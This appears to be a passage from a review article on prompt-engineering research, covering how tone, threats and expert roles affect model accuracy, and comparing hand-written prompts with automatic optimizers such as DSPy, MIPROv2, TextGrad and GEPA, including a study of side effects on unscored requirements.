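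The effect of threats varied among the other models. GPT-4o scored highest with neutral prompts, at 81.3%, and lowest with threats, at 79.3%. GPT-5-nano's score fell much further, from 82.4% with neutral prompts to 71.2% with threats. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with threats, at 90.7% against 89.4%. That difference is seven or eight questions and could be luck, but the GPT-5-nano gap is 63 questions and almost certainly isn't.

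Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone switches a model between modes of reasoning. For example, a threat might make Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more but make GPT-5-nano treat it as a possible attack and put its effort into safety checks. They call these modes speculative, and nobody outside the companies that make the models can easily check them. More simply, some of the harm may have come from irrelevant text of any kind, since the threats and flattery ran to two or three sentences and the neutral prompts had no opening.

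In their next experiment, Kumar and Dobariya (2026, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*) used 570 MMLU questions and the same four models, but gave all seven tones openings of similar length, 18 to 25 words. They also told the models to reason step by step before answering. The table compares the percentage of correct answers in the two experiments.

| Model | Neutral, letter only | Threat, letter only | Neutral, with reasoning | Threat, with reasoning |
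|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 79.3 | 87.8 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 71.2 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 64.2 | 88.3 | 87.0 |

The effect of threats changed direction on three of the four models, and GPT-5-nano's 11-point loss disappeared. The wording of the threats had changed along with their length, so it isn't clear which difference caused this. Either way, a rule about threats is of little use if it reverses when the user asks for reasoning. Written reasoning seems to matter far more than tone, since it raised Flash Lite's neutral score by 17 points.

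An independent test supports this. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried very polite and very rude openings from the original study on 1,446 MMLU questions with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They compared tones question by question, so their tests do provide some evidence about new questions. The only significant effects were in some humanities subjects, where rudeness lowered the accuracy of the GPT and Llama models. When Cai and colleagues pooled the subjects, most of these effects were no longer significant. With 54 comparisons, two or three would look significant by chance.

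All these results come from small or older models, and almost all from multiple-choice questions. They do not support the idea that threats, insults or politeness generally improve accuracy.

### Longer answers and higher costs

Tone affects the length of a model's answers more clearly than their accuracy. Length matters because companies usually charge for output by the token. Kumar and Dobariya found that all four models wrote fewer tokens after the neutral opening than after the polite one. The difference was only 3% for GPT-4o, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 1,222 tokens after the neutral opening and 2,195 after the polite one. Accuracy differed by no more than 3 points between the best and worst tone on any model.

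The rude opening gave GPT-4o its highest accuracy (89.0%) and its shortest answers (223 tokens, against 270 for the neutral opening). But the rude opening included the words "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", and the neutral one asked for "the single letter corresponding to the correct option". Both openings therefore asked for brevity as well as setting a tone, and a polite request for a short answer might have saved as many tokens.

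Output length may also explain some of the differences in accuracy. Kumar and Dobariya looked at 25 questions that Flash Lite got right after the neutral opening and wrong after the rude one. In about 20 of them, the model chose a plausible wrong option after the rude opening, often by taking a shortcut. After the neutral opening, it was more likely to recheck the options before answering. On one physics problem, it wrote 435 tokens after the rude opening and applied a standard formula that didn't fit. After the neutral opening, it wrote more than 10,000 tokens, worked out the motion in full and got the answer right.

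If that is typical, tone affects accuracy partly by changing how much working the model writes, not by making it more willing to help. But longer answers were not always more accurate. Flash Lite wrote the most after the polite opening but was slightly less accurate than after the neutral one.

### Expert roles

Telling a model that it is an expert changes how its answers read and can change what it refuses to do, but there is little sign that it adds knowledge. The practice began soon after ChatGPT's release. According to *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 told users to write "Act as a" followed by a role.

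Early research seemed to support the rule. The 2023 paper that introduced ExpertPrompting, which has the model answer as an expert on the question, reported that the expert's answer was better 48.5% of the time. Vaugrante and colleagues measured accuracy instead and found a gain of only 1%, which could be chance. The results are compatible because the 2023 paper rated general quality, including how helpful the answers seemed, and answers can seem better without being correct more often.

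Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran the broadest test of accuracy. It covered nine open models and 27 tasks with checkable answers, about 21,600 questions in all. Some roles, such as "You are an expert in math", were fixed for a whole task. For others, a second model read each question and named a suitable expert in a broad, focused or niche field, such as history, ancient history or Minoan civilization.

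Expert roles did no significant harm on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of role, but often they didn't help either. Fixed roles brought no significant gain on average, while the tailored roles, focused and niche experts, did. Llama 3.1 70B improved on 37% of tasks with focused experts, but Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks with niche experts, twice as many as it improved on. The tailored roles also gave the models some information, since a label like "expert in Minoan civilization" indicates the question's topic.

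Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models details that should not matter, such as a name or a favorite color. In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 points. They scored each model by the most harmful of twelve names or six colors, and choosing the worst result partly selects for chance, so these scores overstate the typical harm. The details still lowered accuracy on average, which fits the view that models respond to any added text, even when it is irrelevant.

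Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a sharper contrast between how roles affect a model's knowledge and how they affect its manner. They wrote twelve roles, each in a short, medium and long version, and tested them on six models. In their main comparison, accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest.

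The same kind of prompt made models refuse harmful requests more often. A long description of a "Safety Monitor" raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to get around a model's safety training, from 53.2% to 70.9%. The short version raised it by about half as much. These results don't show whether the role also leads a model to refuse harmless requests, which would be a drawback for ordinary users.

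Scores for open-ended writing were more mixed. Hu and colleagues used MT-Bench, in which another model scores answers from 1 to 10, and expert roles raised scores in five of its eight categories. The largest gain was 0.65 points, for extracting information from a text, while coding scores fell by the same amount. Many of these scores have margins of error of about half a point, so the individual gains and losses are less certain than the change in refusals.

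They attribute this to how developers train models. A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, when it reads huge amounts of text, and learns tone, format and refusals later, when developers train it to follow instructions. A role is one more instruction, so it strengthens the behavior learned later and may interfere with recalling facts. This would explain why long role descriptions help refusals most and hurt exam scores most.

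But part of the drop in accuracy may come from the scoring. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on social science questions when given a matching expert role. That is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so the role probably led the model to answer in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B lost only 1 to 3 points on MMLU overall. All the models in the full results are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and larger ones may lose less.

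Two of those models had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, and that training had removed their tendency to refuse harmful requests. They refused almost none, with or without a role. A role could make a model refuse more often only if it already tended to refuse.

Hu and colleagues also built PRISM, a system that selects when to use a role. The model answers practice questions with and without a role and judges which answer is better. It then learns to give the better kind of answer without the role prompt, through a small add-on that switches on only for questions where a role seems likely to help. PRISM raised Qwen2.5 7B's overall score from 71.8 to 73.5 and left its MMLU accuracy unchanged. Always using the matching expert prompt raised the overall score to 72.2. PRISM isn't a prompt optimizer, because it changes the model as well as the input, but like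 EmotionRL it does better than a fixed rule by choosing case by case.

Users mostly ask for explanations and advice rather than answers to multiple-choice questions. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested roles on 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question four times, first with no role and then with a general one such as "You are an expert economist". For the other two answers, a program chose from 38 detailed roles, once by similarity to the question alone and once with a second model making the final choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers out of five on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced them.

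| Role | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Detailed, chosen by similarity | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.78 | 4.35 |
| Detailed, chosen with a second model | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

When models were given a role, their answers seemed more expert and were harder to follow, but accuracy barely changed. This was partly because the prompts encouraged professional terminology. The detailed roles also produced longer answers, and models used as judges tend to favor longer answers, so length may explain some of the apparent depth. Another model rated accuracy, which is weaker evidence than a score against known answers. Choosing roles with a second model worked better than matching them by similarity, but no better than using no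 role.

Whether a role was worth using depended on the type of request. When users asked for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, answers averaged 4.40 with the best-chosen roles and 4.38 with no role. When they asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, answers averaged 4.32 with a role and 4.44 without one. Caution and structure are useful to someone with chest pain, but they can obscure a simple explanation.

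Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared expert roles in an unrelated field, a related field and the right field, and each step closer raised accuracy by an average of only 0.2 points. If a role gave a model access to knowledge it would not otherwise use, the choice of field should make a much bigger difference. Telling a model "You are a cardiologist" adds no cardiology to the prompt, so the user still has to supply any facts the model lacks. The role can bring out the caution, vocabulary and layout that the model associates with cardiologists, but a user can also ask for those directly.

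## Two contests between prompt writers and an optimizer

Most tests of tips, threats and expert roles compare a phrase with a plain prompt. Competing with a program on the same task is a harder test for a human prompt writer. Two studies from 2024 ran this test, and both concluded that the program, DSPy, won. One conclusion is probably right, but the published scores don't support the other.

### What DSPy does

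DSPy is an open-source tool for building software on top of language models. The paper that introduced it, *DSPy* (2023), objected that developers relied on long prompts written by trial and error. Khattab, Zaharia and Potts (2024), in a poster also titled *DSPy*, compared this to setting the numbers inside a machine learning model by hand, which nobody would do.

Instead of a finished prompt, the user gives DSPy four things:

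- what goes in and what should come out, such as a post and a yes-or-no label
- a strategy, such as chain of thought
- some examples, usually with the right answers
- the target metric

DSPy turns these into a prompt and searches for a better one. It can search over instructions, which a language model proposes much as in APE and OPRO, and over worked examples. To make the worked examples, it runs the current prompt on training examples and keeps the runs that score well, including any reasoning the model wrote. Then it tries random combinations of them and keeps the one that does best on the development set.

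People now have models run the search. Willison (2026) had Claude Fable 5 install DSPy and look for improvements to the system prompt of Datasette Agent, a tool that answers questions by querying a database. Fable chose which models to test the prompt on and found, among other weaknesses, that the prompt's description of the database listed only table names.

### Sixty encouraging prompts

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024), who worked at the software company VMware, tested how much "positive thinking" in a prompt helps. They built system prompts from three parts: an opener, a task description and a closer. The opener was a compliment or a role, such as "You are as smart as ChatGPT" or "You are an expert mathematician". The closer was "This will be fun!", "Take a deep breath and think carefully" or "I really need your help!". Any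 part could be blank, so there were 60 combinations, including an empty system prompt.

They tried all 60 on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B, using the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 test questions from the GSM8K math dataset. Every prompt also contained four solved problems, because without them the models answered in whole sentences, and the scoring program accepted only the exact number.

Chain of thought had the largest effect in the study. With an empty system prompt and 100 questions, asking for steps raised accuracy from 9% to 35% for Mistral, from 7% to 47% for Llama 2 13B and from 18% to 63% for Llama 2 70B. Encouragement had a much smaller effect; when the models answered without steps, the best of the 60 system prompts beat the empty one by at most two percentage points.

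When asked to work in steps, Llama 2 70B scored between 62% and 70%, depending on the system prompt. The average was 66.2% and the standard deviation was 1.8 points, so the best prompt scored 2.1 standard deviations above average. Among sixty equally good prompts, the best would typically score 2.3 standard deviations above average by luck, so luck is enough to explain the winning score. The winning prompt was plain, with no encouraging closing line: "You are a professor of mathematics. Solve the following math problem."

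Average scores for each ingredient are steadier than scores for single prompts. The 15 prompts ending with "Take a deep breath and think carefully" averaged 65.8%, and the 15 with no closing phrase averaged 66.5%. "I really need your help!" did slightly better, at 67.1%, and "This will be fun!" slightly worse, at 65.3%. Describing the task made a little more difference: prompts with "Solve the following math problem" averaged 67.0%, against 65.1% for those with no description. Even that gap comes from only 100 questions and may not hold for others.

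Mistral was a partial exception. None of its 60 system prompts scored below the empty one's 35%, and the average was 40.3%. Having some text in the system prompt probably helped Mistral on these questions, although the choice of text mattered little.

### The Star Trek prompt

Battle and Gollapudi then used DSPy to have each model optimize its own prompt. With 50 questions to learn from, Llama 2 70B produced a system prompt that began "Command, we need you to plot a course through this turbulence". It also produced an opening for the answer, styled as a captain's log with a stardate. Battle and Gollapudi called this the highest-scoring optimized prompt and remarked that an affinity for Star Trek apparently improved the model's mathematical reasoning.

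That high score was 66%, on the same 50 questions the optimizer had used to choose the prompt. On 50 other questions, the Star Trek prompt scored 52% and an empty system prompt scored 60%. A gap of four questions is too small to show that the Star Trek prompt does any harm, but there is no sign that it helps.

Some of the other winning prompts were even stranger. One of Mistral's was an instruction to output "even" or "odd" depending on the sum of two numbers, though the model was solving unrelated word problems. It still scored 39% on new questions, four percentage points more than the empty prompt. A prompt for Llama 2 13B included praise for a clever solution to the equation $2x + 3 = 7$ but gave the answer as 4 instead of 2. Useless instructions probably did little harm because the four solved problems showed the models what to do.

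With 100 questions, Llama 2 70B produced its own emotional appeal. The system prompt said that the life of a president's advisor was at stake, and the answer was to begin "With great urgency". Those words were followed by a stray passage about explaining a diagnosis to an elderly patient, which looks left over from the search. The optimizer kept the passage because it selected prompts only by their scores.

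### Did the optimizer win?

The development set for the hand-written prompts was the first 100 questions of the GSM8K test set. The optimizer used a separate 100 from near the end, so neither side had used the other's set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with chain of thought.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First 100 questions** | | | |
| Empty system prompt | 35 | 47 | 63 |
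| Average of the 60 combinations | 40.3 | 45.4 | 66.2 |
| Chosen hand-written prompt | 43 | 47 | 70 |
| Optimized prompt | 39 | 46 | 60 |
| **Later 100 questions** | | | |
| Chosen hand-written prompt | 23 | 25 | 39 |
| Optimized prompt | 43 | 40 | 61 |

In all twelve pairings of a model with a number of questions, each side did as well or better on its own development set. Battle and Gollapudi averaged the two scores, and by that measure the optimizer won eight pairings, tied two and lost two.

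Averaging is defensible, since each side then gets one score inflated by selection and one that is not. But the result then depends heavily on how far the hand-written prompts' scores fell on the later questions. The best hand-written prompt for Llama 2 70B fell from 70% to 39%. Selection noise can't explain that drop, because if luck alone had lifted the prompt above the other 59, its score should have fallen only to about 66%.

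The later questions were probably not much harder, since the optimized prompt scored 61% on them and 60% on the first 100. Selection noise presumably inflated the 61% somewhat, but it would have to be very large to hide a drop of almost 30 points.

The collapse may also have come from a difference in set-up. The hand-written prompts varied only the system prompt, while the optimizer also rewrote the opening of the answer. An opening can affect whether a model ends with a bare number, and the scoring program gave credit only for a bare number. Battle and Gollapudi don't explain the collapse. Scoring the empty system prompt on the later questions would have helped to show whether those questions were harder.

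They also treated a small gap between a prompt's scores on the two sets as a sign that it would generalize well. But a prompt that is equally bad on both sets has no gap, so the size of the gap can't show which prompt is better.

A cleaner check is to compare the optimized prompts with an empty system prompt on questions the optimizer never saw. Over the twelve pairings, the optimized prompt scored higher three times, tied three times and scored lower six times. For Llama 2 70B with 100 questions, the optimized prompt scored 60%, lower than all 60 combinations. That might still be luck, because if two prompts lead to different results on 20 of the 100 questions, chance alone will typically produce a gap of 4 or 5 points.

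So the study provides no good evidence that the optimizer improved performance on new questions. It also doesn't show that optimizers can't do so, because the models were fairly weak and wrote prompts for themselves, and Zhang and colleagues found that OPRO usually did badly under the same conditions. Luck would have mattered considerably less with the full GSM8K test set, but Battle and Gollapudi estimated that running it would take weeks.

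### Twenty hours on one prompt

The other contest had a more skilled human competitor and a better-chosen test. In a case study in *The Prompt Report*, lead author Sander Schulhoff, who had also written a popular guide to prompting, tried to get a model to detect "entrapment" in posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Entrapment is the wish to escape an unbearable situation combined with the belief that every way out is blocked. Clinicians regard it as an important warning sign of a suicidal crisis.

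Two trained coders had labeled 221 posts. Schulhoff got 121 of them as a development set, along with a brief summary of the concept. The other 100 formed the test set.

Simple accuracy would have been a poor metric. Entrapment was present in about a fifth of the test posts, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 80% of the time. The study used F1, which combines two other measures. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged posts that really show entrapment. Recall, $R$, is the share of entrapment posts that the program flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

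$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both measures are high.

At first Schulhoff got no usable labels, because the model responded to the posts with mental health advice. Switching to another version of GPT-4 solved that. Most of the 47 recorded steps, which took about 20 hours in total, then went into trying different prompting techniques. The table shows some of the results on the development set.

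| Contents of the prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of entrapment | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Description and ten labeled posts | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Description, project email, "explicit" instruction, one example of faulty reasoning | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Description, email twice, "explicit" instruction | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| The same, with ten posts and reasoning | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
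| The same, with twenty posts and reasoning | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

The email was from a professor and described the project's goals, and the "explicit" instruction told the model to flag a post only if the writer explicitly said they felt trapped. To get the reasoning, Schulhoff had the model label each post and asked it why. If the label was wrong, he gave the model the right one and asked it to explain that instead. DSPy's search for worked examples automates a similar idea, although it discards the runs that fail.

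DSPy started from the description of entrapment and a request for chain of thought. After 16 iterations, its best prompt contained 15 labeled posts without reasoning and one example with reasoning that the model had written. On the test set, this prompt reached a precision of 0.385, recall of 0.952 and F1 of 0.548. *The Prompt Report* describes this result as much better than those of Schulhoff's prompts on the same posts.

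Schulhoff said in a Latent Space podcast interview, *The Ultimate Guide to Prompting*, that DSPy had won in ten minutes and had changed his mind about automated prompting. Until then, he had expected humans to keep doing prompt engineering for quite a while.

DSPy's 0.548 and Schulhoff's 0.53 are not directly comparable. His score comes from the development set, where he had picked the best of dozens of prompts, so it includes selection noise. DSPy's comes from posts it had not used, so its lead is larger than the two numbers suggest.

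There are still reasons for caution. DSPy ran on a different version of GPT-4, which may have been better at the task. The study tested two DSPy prompts, one of them slightly modified by a person, and reported the better score. The test set was also small. DSPy's figures imply that it flagged 52 posts, including 20 of the 21 entrapment posts. With so few posts, the standard error of F1 is about 0.07.

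Those counts also show that the winner was far from useful on its own, since it raised a false alarm on 32 of the 79 posts without entrapment. Flagging every post would have produced an F1 of 0.35.

### The email pasted twice

The email appeared twice in Schulhoff's best prompt because he had accidentally pasted it twice. When he noticed and removed the extra copy, F1 fell from 0.53 to 0.45. Removing the email altogether lowered it to 0.39. Replacing the names with random ones, to protect people's privacy, lowered it to 0.45. *The Prompt Report* takes the episode as a sign that prompting remains a "difficult to explain black art".

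Luck could explain much of it. Running the same prompt again could change F1 by as much as 0.04, even with settings meant to remove randomness. The loss from deleting the second copy came mostly from recall, which fell from 0.86 to 0.74, a difference of about three posts.

Selection noise also makes later changes look harmful, because a variant of the winning prompt will usually be less lucky than the winner. Schulhoff tried ten more changes after finding his best prompt, and all of them lowered F1. Some were no doubt worse, but even harmless changes would tend to produce this pattern. He also tried three copies of the whole background section, each containing the email once, and got 0.47.

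However, later research shows that repetition can help. A language model processes a prompt in order and can use only the preceding words as context for each word. If the answer options come before the question, the model processes them without any information from the question. When the whole prompt appears twice, the model can use the entire first copy as context for each part of the second.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested repeating the prompt on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When the models answered without reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and significantly lowered it in none. By their fairly lenient standard for significance, chance alone would have produced three or four improvements and as many declines.

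The detailed results fit this explanation. Repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question. Padding the prompt to the same length with periods didn't help, so the extra length was not the cause. The most dramatic result came from a test designed to show off the method, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to give the 25th name in a list of 50. Its accuracy rose from 21% to 97%.

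The benefit mostly disappears when a model reasons in writing. When Leviathan and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, repetition won 5 of 28 tests, lost 1 and made no significant difference in the rest. They point out that written reasoning often starts by restating the question, so the model already repeats it. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-32B. Repeating the question raised the average score by 3.1 points when the prompt asked for a direct answer, but by only 0.7 points with the default prompts.

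What the user repeats also matters. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question, on three question sets that included reading comprehension, and found neither gain nor loss. This result would make sense if repetition helps by letting the model reread the material with the question in mind, because repeating only the question does not repeat the passage.

This research only weakly supports the idea that accidentally repeating the email helped, because Schulhoff's prompt did not repeat the post or the description of entrapment, and it contained examples of written reasoning. Repeating the whole prompt is well supported when the model has to answer at once, but the advice to paste the background in twice rests on results for about three Reddit posts.

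### Who defines the goal

The "explicit" instruction shows what can go wrong when a prompt writer focuses on the score. Schulhoff added it because the model was flagging too many posts. One was by someone who had been demoted, was about to be evicted and expected to become homeless. The coders had not labeled this person as showing entrapment. The instruction reduced false alarms, and he kept it in his later prompts, including the best one.

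However, clinical experts who looked at the posts found that people often express entrapment indirectly. They also cared more about recall than precision, because missing a person at risk is worse than a false alarm. Schulhoff used F1, which weights the two equally, and so preferred a prompt that found 86% of the entrapment posts to one that found 94%. *The Prompt Report* concludes that prompt engineers need to stay in regular contact with people who understand the purpose of the task.

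DSPy's prompt did not include the instruction and found 95% of the entrapment posts in the test set. The program was also optimizing for F1 and would have kept the same instruction if it had improved the score, so the result wasn't due to a better understanding of the clinicians. Its information about entrapment came from the written description and from the labels that trained coders had given the posts. The ten minutes it needed don't include that work. Schulhoff told Latent Space that DSPy's main limitation was its need for labeled answers, which made tasks such as writing a newsletter hard or impossible to optimize.

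Defining the goal can take a lot of work. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models*, a study at Amazon, Itoku, Theil and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to judge whether one concept is required for another, such as verbal communication for mentoring. Four people labeled 973 pairs of concepts and all agreed on only 22% of them. The first rating scale used words like "critical" and "significant", which each person understood differently. The researchers replaced it with a frequency scale and counted a concept as required only if it was always necessary. Settling all the labels took about 50 hours.

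They compared prompts only after that. People expanded a single sentence into a prompt of about ten lines, using what they had learned from these discussions. MIPRO, an optimizer that searches over instructions and examples, produced one of about forty lines. The table shows F1 on roughly 320 test pairs. "Thinking" means the model reasoned at length before answering.

| Model | One sentence | Written by people | Optimized |
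|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The optimizer won every time, by a wide margin with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But its lead shrank to 0.02 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet could think before answering, and a difference that small on 320 pairs could easily be luck. Part of the optimizer's advantage may be that its prompt was four times as long and covered more special cases. People could have written a longer prompt too, though few would have tested as many versions.

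Itoku and colleagues also added worked examples with explanations of the right label. Explanations written by the model usually helped more than those written by people, but the comparison was uneven. MIPRO generated six explanations for each example and kept those that led to the best scores, while the human explanations were notes from the labeling discussions that nobody had selected for this purpose.

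With 200 worked examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an F1 of 0.97 and disagreed with the human labels on only 16 pairs. The annotators reviewed those pairs and decided the model was right every time. They could see its written reasoning and took about a minute per pair, compared with four minutes in the original discussions. The model may have caught 16 mistakes, or a fluent argument for one side may have persuaded the annotators. A review without the model's reasoning would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

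## GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on current models

OPRO has a model write new phrases based on earlier ones and their scores. The model isn't shown the wrong answers, so it has no information about why a phrase failed. Later optimizers are designed to get more information from each test. MIPROv2 estimates which parts of a prompt go with high scores, while TextGrad and GEPA have a model read the failures and write down what to change.

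### How the three optimizers work

MIPROv2 is DSPy's version of a method that Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. It can handle programs that call a model several times, with a separate prompt for each call. It first uses DSPy's usual method to collect worked examples from successful runs. A model then proposes several instructions for each prompt, based on a summary of the data and the program.

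MIPROv2 then has to choose a combination. Ten instructions and ten sets of examples for each of two prompts give 10,000 possibilities. MIPROv2 tries one on a small batch of training questions, updates a statistical estimate of which choices score well, and uses that estimate to pick the next one. Now and then it scores the leading combination on the whole training set, and at the end it returns the one that scored highest on that set. It writes all its instructions before this search begins, so it can't use failures found during the search to write better ones.

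TextGrad (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) uses a model's criticism of answers to improve prompts. The first model call answers a question, and the second criticizes the answer. The third uses the prompt, answer and criticism to explain how the prompt should change, and the fourth rewrites the prompt. In a program with several steps, TextGrad passes the criticism backward from the last step to the first, so that every prompt gets its own feedback. The name is an analogy between this written advice and the gradients used to train neural networks, which show how to adjust each number in a model to reduce its error.

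In one TextGrad example, the starting prompt was to think step by step and give a number. TextGrad replaced this general advice with a procedure for the task, which was to list each item with its quantity, add up the quantities and check the total. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%.

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) also uses written feedback, but it keeps a pool of prompts instead of improving just one. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a loop along these lines:

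1. Pick a prompt from the pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
2. Run it on a few training questions. Record the model's reasoning, its use of tools and any comments from the scoring program, such as an error message from code that failed to run.
3. Have a model read this record, work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
4. Try the new prompt on the same questions. If it beats the old one, score it on a larger development set and add it to the pool.
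5. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the highest average on the development set.

GEPA's first step, choosing which prompt to edit, is the unusual one. It picks among the prompts that score highest, or tie for highest, on at least one development question, and a prompt's chance of being picked is proportional to the number of questions where it does so. For example, if one prompt solves eight of ten questions and another solves only five, including the two that the first misses, a search that always edits the top scorer would ignore the second prompt. GEPA would pick it 5 times in 13, so whatever works in it for those two questions can carry over into later versions. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this rule led to an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the top scorer.

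### GEPA's original results

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks, including competition math, questions that require facts from several documents, and following precise instructions. They compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that updates the model's weights. The table gives average scores.

| | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 45.2 | 53.0 |
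| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | – | 59.1 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | – |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GRPO used 24,000 trial runs per task, while GEPA averaged about 3,900. But on AIME 2025, a high school math competition, GEPA scored 32% and GRPO scored 38%. MIPROv2's prompt lowered the AIME score from 27% to 20%. AIME has only 30 problems, so even GEPA's 10-point gain with GPT-4.1 mini amounts to three problems.

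The largest gain was on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article. GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 38% to 69%. The system searches for documents twice. The starting prompt for the second search contained only an instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary. GEPA's prompt included an instruction to search for what the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gave the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the query should name the region.

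That is good advice, but whoever built the system already knew what the second search was for. TextGrad and MIPROv2 also gained 20 points or more on this task, which suggests that the starting prompt left out a lot. As in Hu and Tang's experiments, some of the gain comes from a weak baseline.

### A preregistered test of side effects

A prompt usually contains several requirements, and an optimizer's target metric may cover only one of them. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (October 2026), Han and Kim measured what happens to the others. They fixed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs, but recorded the plan in their own code repository rather than with an outside registry.

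The model under test was Claude Haiku 4.5, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the new prompts. For the HotpotQA questions, the initial prompt had four requirements:

- reply with a single JSON object (a structured format that programs can read) and nothing else
- cite the titles of the paragraphs that support the answer
- write "UNANSWERABLE" if the paragraphs don't contain the answer
- keep the answer to 20 words

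The optimizers could rewrite all of this, but they received only the exact match score, the share of answers identical to the reference answer. Han and Kim ran each optimizer three times per task and had MIPROv2 change only instructions, without adding worked examples. They then checked the outputs for 450 test questions, with a limit of 200 tokens per output.

Exact match rose by 21 to 34 points, but outputs seemed to meet the other requirements much less often. Citation validity fell by 10.7 points with TextGrad, 22.3 with GEPA and 41.6 with MIPROv2. These figures are new violations minus repaired ones. By the criterion set in advance, all three optimizers had caused damage.

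Han and Kim then noticed that violations of different requirements rose and fell together, and looked for a common cause. Of 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 came from outputs with no readable JSON, which the scoring rule counted as breaking every content requirement. Every unreadable output was exactly 200 tokens long. The optimized prompts had led the model to reason in writing first, and it reached the token limit before it got to the JSON.

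They reran the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens:

| HotpotQA | Token limit | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (%) | 200 | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| | 1,024 | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| No readable JSON (%) | 200 | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of citation validity (points) | 200 | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
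| | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |

With a higher token limit, citations improved slightly instead of getting worse, accuracy rose further, and MIPROv2 went from worst to best. This part of the analysis wasn't in the original plan, but it is hard to doubt that the lower limit caused the earlier damage, since changing only the limit removed every unreadable output.

The optimizers' prompts led models to write out their reasoning, the technique AI Dungeon players found in 2020, even though the prompt said to output only JSON. The optimizers rarely deleted that instruction, and the key phrases of the requirements remained in 61 of 63 cases. A developer reading the optimized prompt would usually have seen the rule, but up to 62% of outputs, depending on the optimizer, broke it by starting with reasoning.

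Reasoning may not account for the whole gain, because exact match also gives no credit for a correct answer in different words. On SQuAD 2.0, where the answer is a short phrase in a single passage, exact match rose from 35% to between 72% and 78% without any truncation. Finding such a phrase doesn't take much reasoning, so the optimized prompts probably raised the score by getting the model to copy the wording and add nothing. The optimizers brought no gain on IFEval, an instruction-following test that the model already passed 91% of the time.

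Han and Kim also tried giving a score of zero to any output that broke a requirement. Strictly valid JSON rose from 19% to 74% of outputs with GEPA and from 64% to 78% with TextGrad, but exact match fell by 6 and 14 points, respectively. MIPROv2 returned the initial prompt. A simpler way to resolve this conflict is to add a reasoning field to the JSON or turn on the model's built-in reasoning. Neither requires a search, and without a comparison against them, it isn't clear how much the optimizers added.

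### When a requirement lowers the score

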